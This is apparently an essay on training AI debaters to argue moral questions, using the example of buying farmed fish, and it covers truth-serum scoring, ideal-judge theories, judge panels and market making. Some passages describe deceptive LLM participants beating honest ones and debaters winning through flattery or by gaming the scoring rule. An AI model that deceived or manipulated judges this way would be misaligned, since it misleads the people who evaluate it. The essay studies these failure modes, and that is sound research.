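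The results by subject are less encouraging. The correlation between a model's average peer-prediction score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Since the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy on humanities questions with answer keys, it would be rash to rely on them for questions without answer keys, such as the moral status of fish.

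Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest participants kept their advantage at two against two, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The researchers say that collusion needs more work, and their proofs cover only a participant that deceives alone.

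### Do moral opinions fit the assumptions?

The truth serum's guarantee holds if respondents share a common prior, each person's view is informative about other people's views, and the group is large.

A common prior means that before forming their own views, the judges agree on how likely each possible spread of opinion is. Lehmann notes that in published data, people often start from very different expectations, and this seems likely for moral opinions too. Someone from a fishing village and someone whose friends are all vegan will have different ideas of what most people think about eating animals.

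The difference can reward a judge for lying. Suppose her honest answer is "wrong", but she expects only 20% of the panel to agree and believes that the others, misled by the campaigners they read, will predict 30% agreement. She expects an information score of ln(0.20/0.30) ≈ −0.41 if she answers honestly and ln(0.80/0.70) ≈ 0.13 if she gives the opposite answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that their method works without a common prior if the pools of participants and experts are large, diverse and drawn from the same population. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy, because it is hard to tailor a lie to so many different people. The fish experimenter could recruit judges from both the village and the vegan café. But the proof also requires a limit on how much people's expectations differ, and the more they differ, the larger the pools have to be.

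The second assumption is easier to defend. Reviewers of the same manuscript tend to agree because they have all read it. Judges who have read the same debate are in a similar position, so one judge's reaction to A's argument is some evidence of how the others will react. Convictions that a judge held before the debate are weaker evidence. If she attributes her view of fish entirely to her grandmother, she can infer little from it about the rest of the panel and has no reason to think it surprisingly common.

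A capable debater might violate this assumption in another way. A human judge has to use her own opinion as a clue to other people's. A language model trained on thousands of opinion surveys may already be able to estimate roughly how many people think an act is "wrong" and how many people would guess think so. Its own view then adds almost nothing to its forecast. If the experimenter scores the model against a human panel, the model scores highest by giving the answer it predicts will be surprisingly common, regardless of its own view.

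Group size depends mainly on money. To check a judge's prediction that one person in 16 will say "wrong", the experimenter needs at least 16 answers. Each session of the COVID-19 experiment took 11 minutes, and at that rate a panel of 100 would spend more than 18 hours in total on a single debate. To save money, the experimenter could convene panels for a small sample of debates and use a trained model in place of panels for the rest.

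### When everyone makes the same mistake

Even if all the assumptions held, the truth serum would reveal only what people believe. Its formula uses only their answers and predictions, so every score in the table would be the same whether buying farmed fish is gravely wrong or perfectly innocent.

Scoring claims against other people's answers is less of a problem on factual questions, because the facts usually help to cause the opinions. A bad manuscript, for example, gets bad reviews mostly because it is bad. If moral truths influence people's opinions in a similar way, perhaps through careful reasoning, then sincere answers are some evidence of them. But opinions about eating fish also depend on what people grew up eating, and that shared influence would make the answers just as easy to predict from one another.

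Suppose that buying farmed fish is wrong, but 95 of the 100 judges grew up thinking that fish don't matter. If everyone correctly predicts that 5% will say "wrong", every judge scores zero, including the five who are right. If people had predicted only 3%, the five would each have an information score of ln(0.05/0.03) ≈ 0.51. But five judges with any other equally rare and equally underpredicted opinion would get the same score, even if the opinion were arbitrary, such as that it is wrong to eat fish on Tuesdays. The bonus for rare answers usefully protects dissenters from pressure to conform, but it protects them equally when their views are baseless.

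Copies of a single model are even more likely to share a mistake. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that their 64 responses automatically have a common prior because they come from the same model. This satisfies one of the truth serum's assumptions, but it also means that a false belief from the model's training can appear in all 64. They write that their results "say nothing about correctness" and that the same reward would preserve the errors of a model with wrong beliefs.

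Using models from different developers should help somewhat. Qiu and colleagues found that their method still worked with participants from several model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, so it doesn't merely reward participants for resembling the majority. But different models were trained on much of the same text, and they may have learned the same attitudes to fish from it.

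An experimenter can look for shared factual mistakes, but not moral ones, by adding questions whose answers she knows, such as how farms kill salmon. If the panel confidently agrees on a false answer, she knows not to treat its agreement as evidence on that subject.

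## What an ideally informed judge would conclude

A hundred judges who grew up thinking that fish don't matter may all be wrong, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error. They might discover it if they learned enough about fish and thought about the question for long enough. Idealized reflection is the thinking a judge would do with full information, enough time and no errors of reasoning. An experimenter could reward the debater whose answer the judge would endorse after such reflection, even if she disagrees with it now.

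Suppose the fish judge reports a credence of 0.40 that buying farmed fish is wrong, but would report 0.70 after idealized reflection. (These numbers are also invented.) If each debater's reward equals the judge's credence in its position, A gets 0.40 if the reward is based on her present view and 0.70 if it is based on her ideal one. But nobody ever observes the 0.70, and it isn't clear what it refers to, because philosophers have described the ideal judge in several ways.

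### Five versions of the ideal judge

Philosophers have found the idea of an ideal observer in David Hume and Adam Smith, as Kawall notes, but perhaps the best-known defence is Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On Firth's theory, an act is wrong if any ideal observer would react to it with something like disapproval. According to an online entry from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can vividly imagine every situation, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth limited her knowledge to nonmoral facts because the definition would be circular if she already knew which acts were wrong.

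Firth's observer is imaginary and isn't based on any particular person. If Firth is right, A and B are arguing about how the same observer would react, so they really do contradict each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) counts this in the theory's favor. The later theories start with an actual person and imagine an improved version of her, so they leave open whether the right answer could differ between two judges.

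Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a way to improve the judge, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. She brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it survives this process. Nobody may use prestige, rewards, threats or value-laden language to influence her, so much ordinary debate would fail Brandt's test.

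Peter Railton (1986) makes the improved person an adviser. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post co-written by crazy88, explains why with the example of someone going to the cinema. Her fully informed self would not want to look up when the film starts, because she already knows, but her actual self needs to. Railton therefore asks what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning.

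In David Lewis's less demanding dispositional theory (1989), something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

Michael Smith proposed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires coherent. Smith expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires.

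| Version | What it defines | Information | Reasoning | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Right and wrong | Every nonmoral fact, vividly imagined | Consistent | Impartial and dispassionate |
| Brandt | Rational desire | Relevant available facts, vividly and repeatedly | No logical errors | Changes only as the facts change her desires |
| Railton | A person's own good | Full and vivid | No errors | Her own |
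| Lewis | Value | Fullest possible imagination | No special requirement | Her own |
| Smith | Reasons for action | All relevant truths, no false beliefs | Correct deliberation | Changes only as her desires become coherent |

Of these definitions, only Firth's is directly about wrongness. Railton's adviser might tell the fish judge to eat more salmon for the sake of her heart, but that wouldn't settle whether buying it is wrong. To use the other definitions in a debate, an experimenter would have to ask the improved judge the moral question itself.

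The ideal judge's character is the most contentious criterion. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that an ideal moral reaction has to come from a passionate being, partly because passion provides a motive to act. A judge who feels nothing about a dying fish could easily reach a different answer from one who is moved by it.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version for AI, based on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. This idealizes people's information, reasoning and character, and uses their own wishes as the standard for character. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict what humanity as a whole would wish under these conditions and pick out the desires that converge.

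As crazy88 and a co-author point out, Yudkowsky's proposal serves a different purpose from most of the philosophical theories. A philosopher who defines value needs a definition that gives a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky wanted a way for an AI to find out what people value, accurately enough for things to go well. A debate experimenter also needs a method rather than a definition, so she can accept faults that would disqualify a definition.

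### Mistakes by the judge's own lights

Suppose B tells the judge that every fish farm stuns its fish before killing them, and the judge concludes that buying farmed fish is not wrong because she believes B. If B's claim is false, her verdict was a mistake. We can call it a mistake without knowing whether buying farmed fish is wrong, because she would withdraw the verdict if she learned the claim was false.

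A judge may answer when she is tired and lost track of debater A's argument an hour ago, or she may agree with A because it told her that kind people avoid eating fish. She would reject those verdicts after a night's sleep or once she noticed the flattery. An experimenter who rewards debaters according to the judge's final view rewards them as much for these verdicts as for ones she would stand by.

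*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes a similar point against the view that an act is wrong for a person whenever she disapproves of it. On that view she can never be mistaken, so she can't make moral progress and has no reason to reflect. She would have no reason to listen to a debate either.

Idealized reflection also keeps the standard tied to the judge's own values. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, criticizes full-information theories but grants the appeal of thinking that a person's good depends on something in herself. The main worry about overruling a judge's verdict was that experimenters would substitute their own values. With this standard, they could overrule a bad verdict without doing so. Irving and Askell had much the same idea in mind when they described values corrected by reflection.

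However, information alone may not change the judge's view much. Even proof that farmed fish suffer brought her only to 0.50, and if she can't work out how much a fish's pain matters from the facts she already has, it is hard to see how the remaining facts would help. She might change her mind if she imagined the fish's situation more vividly or noticed that she treats dogs differently. But then we would have to specify, as part of the idealization, how much weight she should give to a vivid image or to consistency, and we can't learn that from biology.

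### Whether the theory has a reason to idealize

*Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) questions whether these theories can justify improving the judge. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep her watch's battery charged, because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong.

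The same choice arises for the ideal judge. If she detects moral truths that exist independently of her, it makes sense to improve her, but her attitudes don't explain why those truths are true. If her attitudes make an answer right, the theory needs some other reason to prefer her improved attitudes to the ones she has.

Enoch rejects several reasons for idealizing. Idealized theories give more plausible answers than unidealized ones, but he thinks a theory needs more than plausible results in its favor. People trust calm and informed reactions more, but he thinks this is because they assume those reactions track an independent truth. He concedes that his objection has less force against a theory that openly revises our ordinary idea of value.

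Sobel offers a reason for requiring full information that Enoch had not considered. To find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has her cleanse her palate between samples and varies the order, so that she responds to the ice cream rather than to a lingering taste of toothpaste. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance and can even run the test double-blind. Full information similarly makes sure that people's desires respond to the things themselves, because someone who wants a thing under a false description doesn't, in a sense, want the thing as it is.

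Sobel's defense concerns a person's own good, but part of it applies to the fish question. A shopper who pictures a mountain stream when she approves of buying salmon is approving of something other than what is in her basket. That is a reason to correct her beliefs and imagination, but not to make her impartial or dispassionate, so an experimenter who wants those traits in an ideal judge has to argue for them separately. As Sobel admits, ice cream is an unusually favorable example, because most people agree that the taster's liking settles which flavor is best for her. Philosophers disagree about whether anybody's attitudes settle the fish question.

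Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But an experimenter can mostly stay out of this dispute. If there is an independent moral truth, she should inform the judge for the same reason she would charge a watch, which is to make it more accurate. If there isn't, she can use Sobel's reason. Either way, the judge should learn whether farms really stun their fish.

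### Experiences that don't fit in one mind

Sobel had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that full information was unworkable. On his view, a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one may leave her unable to judge another. Someone who has had many first kisses, for example, can't experience one as she would have if nobody had ever kissed her.

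An ideal judge who tried to live every relevant life in turn would remember the earlier lives during the later ones, so she wouldn't live them as an ordinary person does. Sobel considers giving her amnesia after each life and restoring all her memories at the end. But when she suddenly remembered everything, she might go mad, or be so different from the people who lived those lives that she misjudged them. A person's ideal self at 20 might also give different advice from her ideal self at 60. An ideal self might even decide that the ordinary person is so limited that she would be better off dead.

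Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also attacks the idea of a "birds-eye point of view" over all of one's possible lives. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations full information accounts remove help shape our capacity to value things.

The fish question involves very different lives, including those of a worker on a salmon farm in a village with no other employer and someone who has been vegan since childhood. If salmon are conscious, the salmon's life matters most, but no human judge could live it and then return to making human decisions about what to eat.

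The main reply in *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer gwern, is to reject the premise that the ideal judge must never err. A reasoner following almost any moral theory can face a question it can't compute an answer to, so requiring infallibility would rule out those theories too. A thesis by Stephen Campbell, which gwern discusses, makes the milder point that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise.

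Another reply, from crazy88 and a co-author, is to use many judges instead of one. An AI would simulate versions of a person from different times and paths of development, and have some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. Each member would live only one life, so none would need amnesia, but none could compare her life with all the others either. Choosing members at random might also produce "a vote by the mad" if most possible lives would drive the person insane.

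For a debate, a standard that requires the ideal judge to have less information seems better. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs. We can easily imagine a judge who has no false beliefs about fish farms and knows whatever the relevant experts could tell her.

Loeb pointed out that if "informed" means informed by the science of one's day, this version implausibly makes what is good for a person depend on when she lives. The fish judge's ideal answer might change with the next study of fish pain. An experimenter can tolerate this because she can rerun the debate, but she would be rewarding the best answer available now and shouldn't describe it as final.

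### When the ideal self is a stranger

Rosati also objects, as Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review, that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not care about what her ideal adviser cares about. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle describes a similar intuition behind desire-based theories, that the goals by which we evaluate someone's life must not be completely alien to her own.

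A mind that knew everything about every fish, fishery and economy would be very unlike a shopper at a fish counter. Suppose it concluded that buying farmed fish is wrong, for a reason no human could follow. Debater A would win for giving the same answer, even though nothing A said was related to that reason. It also isn't obvious that the judge should accept the conclusion, since nobody would decide how to treat a goldfish by asking what it would want if it had human knowledge.

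Sobel replies that people typically aren't alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town who ask people with similar tastes where to eat don't regard the desires they form from the answers as foreign. He also argues that deferring to all of a person's actual desires wouldn't prevent alienation either, because she can find some of them alien. Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of her motivation, so a full-information theory can take them into account.

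These replies work well when the improved judge has read a few more reports, but less well when she has become godlike. Somewhere in between, she stops being a better-informed version of the judge and becomes someone else, and no fact about fish or about her seems to determine where this happens.

Letting the judge decide how far to idealize her, as Yudkowsky's wording suggests, doesn't solve the problem. If she chooses as she is now, her ignorance affects the choice. If her ideal self chooses, somebody has to say which ideal self, which is the question she was supposed to settle. Requiring the ideal self to approve of the process that produced her doesn't help, because someone who spent a year reading only A's pamphlets might well believe they had taught her the truth.

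Even if all these problems had answers, the judge could still reject what her ideally informed self would conclude. If she learned that she would stop caring about fish after a thousand years of study, she might treat that as advice or as a reason to avoid the study. If there are no independent moral truths, it is hard to say what would make her wrong to reject the conclusion.

### Two informed judges who disagree

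Imagine two copies of the fish judge, each starting with a credence of 0.40 that buying farmed fish is wrong.

The first copy spends a month studying the evidence about suffering. She learns how crowded the pens are, what parasites do to the fish, and how the fish die, and she comes to see salmon as victims. Then she visits a village where the school and the shop depend on wages from the farm. She feels for the workers and concludes that the government should help them find other jobs.

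The second copy goes to the village first and comes to see fish farming as decent work that keeps a community alive. When she later reads about the pens and the killing, she is shocked, and concludes that farms should keep fewer fish and stun them properly. By the end, both copies know the same things.

| Order of evidence | Start | After the first month | After both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering, then livelihoods | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
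| Livelihoods, then suffering | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The evidence about suffering tripled the first copy's odds, and the evidence about livelihoods then cut them by a quarter. The second copy saw the evidence about livelihoods first, which halved her odds, and the evidence about suffering then doubled them, back to their starting value.

If each body of evidence had a fixed strength, the order wouldn't matter. Multiplying the odds by 3 and by 0.5 gives a credence of 0.50 in either order. The copies end with different credences because the evidence each one saw first changed how much weight she gave to the rest.

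If the copies disagreed on a factual question, such as whether salmon feel pain, usually at least one would have made an error, and both could reread the same studies to find it. But they disagree about how much a fish's pain counts against a person's job, and neither has a correct weighting to check her answer against. People come to care about things partly by living near them, so each copy could say that her own first month taught her what matters and that the other's distorted her judgment.

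Perhaps they haven't reflected enough. They could argue with each other, or repeat the two months in the opposite order, and they might eventually agree. Smith's theory depends on something like that happening. But nobody has shown that it would, and Irving and Askell expected some disagreements to remain after any amount of reflection.

The two copies may still agree on a lot. Both think that farms should stun fish before killing them, and both would condemn torturing a fish for fun. When every reasonable way of informing the judge leads to the same answer, it hardly matters which way the experimenter picks. A standard can be vague in borderline cases and still rule some answers out, just as "bald" is vague but clearly doesn't describe someone with a full head of hair. But debates are most useful on questions where different reasonable ways of informing the judge lead to different answers.

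### What to pay when the answers come apart

An experimenter who fixed a single order would largely reward whichever debater's evidence came first. She could instead average over orders, which here gives 0.50, a tie. Ten bodies of evidence can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so she would have to sample them.

Averaging does give the debaters a sensible incentive. If A finds an argument that raises the first copy from 0.60 to 0.65 and the second from 0.40 to 0.45, A's average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.55. An argument that gains 0.05 with only one copy is worth half as much. Training would therefore favor arguments that don't depend on reaching the judge first.

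But the 0.50 can mislead anyone who asks the trained system about fish. Neither copy has a credence of 0.50, and a tie between two settled, opposed views is different from a tie that reflects ignorance. The experimenter could instead reward each debater only for its lowest share across the orders. A would receive 0.40, as would B, which gets 0.40 from the first copy and 0.60 from the second. That leaves 0.20 unassigned, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the debaters might benefit from cooperating. If she restores the zero-sum game by subtracting one debater's lowest share from the other's, she gets the same result as subtracting their average shares. It is simpler to reward the average share during training and have the system tell users that informed people may end up on either side.

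### Winning by describing the ideal judge

All these payments require someone to find out what the informed copies would think. In practice, the experimenter would have to ask the judge to guess or a model to predict it.

The experimenter should learn nothing from the judge's guess about what she would conclude with full information, beyond what her current credence already shows. Suppose she thinks full information would move her credence to either 0.80 or 0.20, with equal probability. She then expects to end at 0.50, and if she trusts her better-informed self, her credence should already be 0.50. If she says "0.40 now, but 0.70 if I knew everything", she either doesn't trust that self or hasn't thought her answer through. Basing rewards on her guess is therefore much like basing them on her verdict, except that the debaters have something new to argue about.

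The debaters can argue about what the ideal judge is like. Suppose the judge thinks a compassionate ideal judge would have a credence of 0.80 in "wrong" and a dispassionate one 0.30. She first gives the compassionate version a probability of 0.2, so her guess is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40. A then argues movingly that no truly wise person could be cold, and she raises that probability to 0.7. Her guess is now 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.65, and A wins without having said anything about fish. B can answer with Firth's case for dispassion, and A can answer with Rankin's case against it, but the judge has no way to check either.

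A cruder tactic is for debater A to tell the judge, "You would agree with me if you knew more." The judge can't refute this, because A can treat any doubt she raises as a sign that she has more to learn. But B could say the same thing, so the experimenter could tell judges to ignore any remark about the ideal judge that would work equally well for the other side.

Sobel doubts that philosophers idealize in order to rig the results, because nobody can know much about what a highly idealized person would want, and so appealing to such a person is a poor way to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. But a debater only has to convince the judge that the idealized person would agree with it, which is easier the less anyone knows about them.

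Using a model to predict the ideal verdict replaces one problem with others. A commenter on the post by crazy88 suggests that an AI might learn to predict a person's decisions, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the prediction again. If she reaches for a glass of bleach that she mistakes for water, the AI can work out that she wants water. This requires separating what she believes from what she values, and the commenter expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy. There are also no examples of ideal verdicts to train the model on, so its developers would have to decide what an ideal judge thinks about fish, or at least how she thinks, and the debaters would then learn to please the developers.

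A debater can make a testable claim about what a better-informed judge would conclude if it says what she would learn. If it claims that she would change her mind once she knew how farms kill salmon, it can show her the records, and the experimenter can see whether she changes her mind. A debater that claims she would care more about salmon if she could fully imagine being one has no such records to show her, though it could ask her to try.

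## Judging later, more than once, and in groups

Nobody can give the fish judge full information and unlimited time, but an experimenter can ask her again after a week, after a better reply from the losing side, or after she has talked to other judges. The experimenter can then reward the debaters based on her later answer instead of her first. These procedures are practical substitutes for long reflection, and they can change which debater wins.

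### How a week's delay can reverse a ranking

Suppose two judges both start with a credence of 0.40 that buying farmed fish is wrong, and each reads a different debate. (All the numbers about fish are again invented.)

| | Before | Straight after | A week later | Immediate change | Change after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Debate 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.20 |

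Rewarding A for the immediate change favors debate 1, where A might have described a salmon suffocating on ice. Rewarding the change that remains after a week favors debate 2, where A might have pointed out that the judge already objects to treating dogs this way. If the experimenter rewards a weighted average of the two changes, the debates tie when the later change has 60% of the weight, because 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 and 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.20 both equal 0.22. A gets a higher reward for debate 2 only if the later change has more weight than that.

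A judge's later number may be better or worse than her earlier one. The first judge's drop from 0.80 to 0.50 may mean that she saw through an emotional appeal or thought of a good objection. But she may also have forgotten A's best point, or her answers to moral questions may vary that much from week to week.

### What each procedure should remove

In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), the philosopher John Rawls wanted to test moral principles against people's judgements about particular cases, so he first had to decide which judgements to trust. He called the ones he trusted considered judgements. They concern real conflicts, and the judge neither gains from her answer nor suffers for it. She has looked into the facts, and everyone involved has had a fair chance to put their side. She feels certain of her judgement, and it is stable, meaning that competent judges also reach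 it at other times and places.

Most of the procedures correspond to one of these conditions.

| Procedure | What it should remove | Rawls's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again after a week | Passing moods, and flattery that wears off | Stability over time |
| Give the losing side one more reply, then ask again | An advantage from objections nobody had raised | A fair chance for each side |
| Show the speeches to different judges in different orders | An advantage from speaking first or last | Stability across judges |
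| Combine separate votes | One person's quirks | Stability across judges |
| Keep the answers private | Worry about what friends will think | Nothing to gain or fear |

Rawls's condition about certainty suggests giving more weight to confident votes. His requirement that considered judgements be intuitive, meaning that the judge doesn't reach them by consciously applying a moral principle, fits debate badly. He needed it because he planned to test principles against the judgements. Debate experimenters don't plan to do this, so they can drop the requirement, which would prevent A from ever winning by arguing from a principle.

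Asking a judge to explain herself may achieve some of the same things. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a donated kidney, four participants changed their minds as they reasoned about whether some fact about a patient mattered. Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents should count. The fish judge could write down her reasons before giving her verdict, which would take ten minutes instead of a week.

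### How much moral judgements change without a debate

An experimenter needs to know how much people's answers change without a debate before crediting a debate with a lasting change. Helzer and colleagues (2017) tested 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart, on trolley problems and similar dilemmas. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which the researchers interpreted as high consistency.

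Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found the same correlation, but their other measures look less reassuring. They asked 288 people to rate six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then again six to eight days later. Nearly half the ratings (49%) changed. In 14% of cases the person crossed the midpoint, for instance from thinking the agent should sacrifice someone to thinking he shouldn't, and these reversals averaged more than half the scale. More than half the participants reversed themselves on at least one dilemma, although the experimenters had shown them no arguments in between.

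This would matter less if people were changing their minds for good reasons, so the researchers brought 241 of them back for a third session. A change based on reasons should usually last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their minds, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking barely predicted who would change. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgements about dilemmas, so judgements about dilemmas probably aren't unusually unstable.

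If one in seven judges switches sides in the week after a debate about fish, the experimenter can't conclude that they have been reflecting. She needs a control group that answers the same question twice without reading the debate.

The control group also lets her correct for regression to the mean. Suppose that judges' average credence is 0.60 and she recruits those who say 0.40. Some of them will have answered lower than they usually do. With a retest correlation of 0.66 and the same spread of answers each week, she should expect their average to rise to 0.60 − 0.66 × 0.20 ≈ 0.47 without any debate. Debater A would wrongly get credit for that rise of 0.07. She can remove this error by subtracting the change in a control group with the same starting answers.

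Later judgments are still noisy. If a judge's credence typically varies by 0.15 from week to week, the experimenter needs about 18 judges for each debate for the later difference of 0.10 between debates 1 and 2 to be twice its standard error.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tried to identify the kind of change behind such instability. In each session, participants made 60 choices, each between two hypothetical kidney patients. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated choices changed about 6% to 20% of the time. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight listed facts favored the same patient. People who took longer to answer were somewhat less consistent, perhaps because they found the choices harder, so experimenters shouldn't assume that a slow answer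 is a settled one.

Some participants changed their choices because they came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow legitimate changes of mind and ignore tiredness or inattention. But they say it is hard to tell from people's choices alone why they changed. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking, for example, may have decided that it is irrelevant or may have got bored.

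Repeating a question in the same words also doesn't remove the effects of wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against relying on some moral judgements. The fish experimenter could ask in the first week whether buying farmed fish is wrong, and in the second week whether it is acceptable. If a judge says yes to both, their view depends on the wording.

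### Discussion and votes

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, combines several of these procedures. A random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups with a moderator, questions experts, and answers the survey again. Participants don't have to agree, and they give their final answers privately. An experimenter could do the same with a panel of debate judges, but a change in the panel's opinion wouldn't show that the opinion had improved.

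Researchers need factual questions to test whether groups judge better. Carro and colleagues (NeurIPS 2026) found that debate made people more accurate, and their experiment also tested several kinds of group. It used judgements from 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion and mirror-image biological molecules. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again.

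| Procedure | Correct before (%) | Correct after debate or advice (%) | Correct after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Debate, then discussion among two to four people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
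| Debate, then majority vote of three | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Debate, then confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |

Only the single-judge debate and the two kinds of vote produced statistically significant gains. In the single-judge debates, 20.7% of people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4.3% did the reverse. The adviser did slightly more harm than good, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

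In Carro and colleagues' study, discussing the debates didn't make judges more accurate overall. The discussions lasted three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak, and about as many people lost the right answer as gained it. Their result doesn't settle whether discussion helps, since they cite earlier research in which one minute of small-group discussion improved on people's separate answers. Perhaps the debates had already covered most of what the judges could tell each other.

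The majority votes gained more, but most of that gain also came from the debates. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. A majority vote amplifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). That is about 0.43 when p = 0.45 and about 0.65 when p = 0.60, so a 15-point improvement in each judge becomes a 22-point improvement in the group.

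In a confidence-weighted vote, a judge who says "wrong" with a confidence of 85 outvotes two who say "not wrong" with confidences of 45 and 30. Both before and after the debates, weighted votes were right in only two more of the 72 groups than simple majorities were. There is better evidence that more confident judges tend to be more accurate. After reading a debate, people in the debate and discussion experiments were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75.

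Carro and colleagues left out moral and political questions because a change of belief on them wouldn't necessarily show better judgement. The voting formula makes a panel more accurate than its members if they are usually right and less accurate if they are usually wrong, and no one knows which is true of the experimenter's panel on the fish question.

### Panels of AI judges

Replacing human judges with models would make repeated judging much cheaper. But results were mixed when weaker models judged debates in the same experiment. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

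The researchers also formed panels of three or seven judges, instructing some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved each judge further toward its assigned belief. Discussion then moved the judges toward the majority view. With three judges, those in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

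Minority judges with the true belief also gave way more often than minority judges with the false one (25.8% against 17.7%), although they were more confident. This is a concern for a method that relies on the truth being easier to defend. But with three judges the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for confidence, and in panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges with the false belief gave way more often. The accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion.

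The instructions may explain part of this. They told the judges to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it for good reasons, and a model may have followed the first instruction more closely when its assigned perspective was false. Still, an experimenter using AI panels should mix the models and collect separate votes. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

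### Paying for a prediction of the judge's final view

If giving the losing side one more reply is useful, the experimenter could keep adding replies until nothing changes the judge's mind. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a way to train models toward that point. It uses two models, a market maker and a trader:

1. The market maker predicts the credence that the judge will report at the end.
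2. The trader gives an argument.
3. The market maker reads it and revises its prediction. The trader's reward is the size of the change, in either direction.
4. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The judge then reads the arguments and reports her credence, and the market maker earns more the closer its predictions came.

After training, the developers keep the market maker and discard the trader.

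The name comes from an analogy with a betting market. Suppose a share pays $1 if the judge ends up saying "wrong" and costs $0.40, so a trader with a dollar can buy 2.5 shares. If she then reveals an argument that raises the probability of "wrong" to 0.60, her shares are worth $1.50. If her best argument would instead lower the probability to 0.20, she does better to spend the dollar on "not wrong" shares at $0.60 each, which are worth about $1.33 in total once she reveals it. She can profit from any argument that moves the probability away from the current price, so a stable price suggests that no available argument would move the probability much.

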